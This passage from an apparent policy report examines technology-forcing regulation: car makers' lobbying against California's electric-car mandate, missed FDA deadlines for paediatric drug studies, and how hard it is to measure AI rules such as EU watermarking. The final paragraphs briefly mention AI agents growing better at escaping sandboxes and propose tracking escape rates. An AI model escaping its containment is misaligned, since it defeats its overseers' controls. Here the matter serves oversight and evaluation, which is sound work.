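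The car makers also tried to change the rule. Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, used patents and sales to study how manufacturers combined innovation with political influence between 1990 and 2013. Such lobbying makes the effect of a postponement very hard to measure. If a firm puts its effort into lobbying instead of batteries, it will have few patents and the state may well grant relief. The lack of invention would then have helped to cause the relief, rather than resulted from it.

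The later success of electric cars does not prove that the mandate worked either. By the time they sold in large numbers, phone and laptop makers had paid for years of battery improvements, several governments were subsidising buyers, and China had built a large battery industry. The mandate may have helped, and Lee and colleagues credit it with encouraging hybrids too. But sales figures cannot show how much of the progress would have happened without it, or how much sooner electric cars would have arrived if California had kept its 1998 date.

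### Drug studies that companies must finish by a date

A law can also require firms to do research by a set date without requiring the research to succeed. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require companies to test certain new drugs in children. Many of these studies are unfinished when the drug is ready for approval in adults, so the FDA approves it and sets a deadline for finishing them. In the meantime, doctors may prescribe the drug to children, usually based on experience and adult data.

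Companies have often missed these dates. Medical Xpress' *Few mandatory pediatric postmarketing studies completed* (2018) reports on a study in which Thomas Hwang and colleagues examined 114 new drugs and new uses of drugs approved between 2007 and 2014. After a median of 6.8 years, companies had completed only 33.8% of the required paediatric studies.

McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024:

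- companies completed 54, or 24.3%, by the original date;
- they completed another 68 late, which brought the total to 55%;
- 126, or 56.8%, received a later date, either through an extension or because a new study replaced the old one. The average change was 2.9 years.

The original deadlines required companies to finish 92% of the studies within ten years of approval, but companies finished about 60% in that time. Completion rates have not improved much over time. McGonigle and colleagues estimate that companies finished about 25% of studies within five years, compared with 27% in the earlier study of drugs approved from 2007 to 2014, although the two groups overlap.

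Companies completed 71% of the simplest studies, which measured how a child's body processes a drug, but only 47% of those testing whether the drug works. New approvals for children took an average of 5.7 years to appear on the label, while warnings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective for children took 8.3 years. Only seven drugs received such a warning, so the difference could have causes other than reluctance to publish warnings.

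Some of the delay is probably unavoidable. Some of the diseases are rare in children, and parents have little reason to enrol a child in a trial when a doctor can already prescribe the drug. The FDA grants about 70% of requests for more time, but its published reasons are too vague to show which requests were justified. One category, for example, is "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management".

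The FDA also had little power over late companies. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, examined 137 studies for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019 and found that 65 were delayed. The FDA could send a formal letter only after a study's final deadline had passed, and it sent letters about nine of the delayed studies. Seven of the nine were still unfinished a median of about four years after the letter.

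At the time, the law let the FDA fine companies over late studies in adults but not in children. Companies were also more likely to finish adult studies on time. The fines may have contributed to this difference, but trials in adults are also shorter and easier to recruit for. The FDA has since gained a new power, and *Promises, Pitfalls, and Paths Forward for the Pediatric Research Equity Act* (Pagano, Green and colleagues, 2026) urges the agency to use it to get studies finished on time. If completion improves for children's studies and stays level for adults', that will be much better evidence of the effect of enforcement.

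European data offer some evidence of what companies do once a product is on sale. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* covers medicines that the EU authorised for adults between 2010 and 2014. After a median of seven years, companies had completed 38% of the required paediatric studies. Studies planned for completion after the medicine was authorised were 89% less likely to be complete than those planned for completion before. Later due dates and harder trials could explain some of that gap, but a company also has a much stronger reason to finish a study while it is waiting for permission to sell.

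The law still seems to have produced useful research, though often years late. Of the 117 drugs with paediatric studies due by the end of 2024, 64 gained information about children on their labels, and companies might have run far fewer of these studies if the law had not required them. AI regulators face a similar choice when a developer wants to release a model first and evaluate it fully afterwards. The drug record is a good reason to require at least the most important tests before release.

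### The missing studies of postponement

The studies above measure what happened under deadlines that governments often moved, but none compares firms that received relief with similar firms that did not. Most railroads got extra time to install automatic braking, and the few that finished without an extension were probably different from the others to begin with, so comparing the two groups may not show the effect of the extra time.

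A better study would examine relief that firms received for reasons unrelated to their progress. If a law gave extra time to firms below a certain size, for example, researchers could compare firms just above and just below the limit, which would otherwise be much alike. The EU's grace period for marking AI content is less suited to this kind of comparison, because providers knew the cut-off date in advance and could choose which side of it to launch on.

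Researchers are also more likely to study rules that led to new technology. The rules on cars and scrubbers produced thousands of patents and a technology visibly in use, while New Jersey's handgun law produced no qualifying product to study. A review of published studies will therefore tend to make technology-forcing look more successful than it is.

### Why AI rules are hard to measure

No study appears to show that an AI rule changed spending, patents or scientific papers on watermarking, evaluation or other safety tools. One reason is that the rules are new. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so most of those filed after the EU's marking duty began in August 2026 will not appear until 2028. Patents may also be a poor measure, because AI developers publish many of their methods as papers and keep others secret.

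Papers appear sooner, but their number would probably have grown even without a rule, because the whole field has grown. Comparing countries, as researchers did for nitrogen oxides, is also difficult because the large developers sell the same models almost everywhere, and Anthropic applies its EU watermark worldwide.

Comparing technologies may work better. The EU's code on marking requires watermarks for longer text but leaves forensic detection optional. If the number of papers and products on text watermarking grew much faster than the number on forensic detection after the code appeared, that would suggest the requirement had an effect. The comparison would still overstate the gain if researchers had merely moved from one subject to the other.

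Even a clear increase in research would not show that people were safer. The full limit on carbon monoxide from cars stayed the same throughout the delay, so every improvement in catalysts brought cars closer to it. But a watermark has to survive rewriting tools that keep improving, and a sandbox has to contain agents that are getting better at escaping, so developers could produce more safety inventions every year and still fall behind those tools and agents.

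The car studies may also be too pessimistic because software can change much faster than a production line. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their sandboxes within weeks in 2026, whereas car makers needed years to put a new catalyst into production. To find out whether AI safeguards are becoming more effective, evaluators would have to repeat the same kind of test on each new generation of models, measuring, for example, how often a watermark survives rewriting by the best available model or how often an agent escapes its sandbox. Regulators who want to judge whether a deadline worked should start collecting those results before it takes effect.
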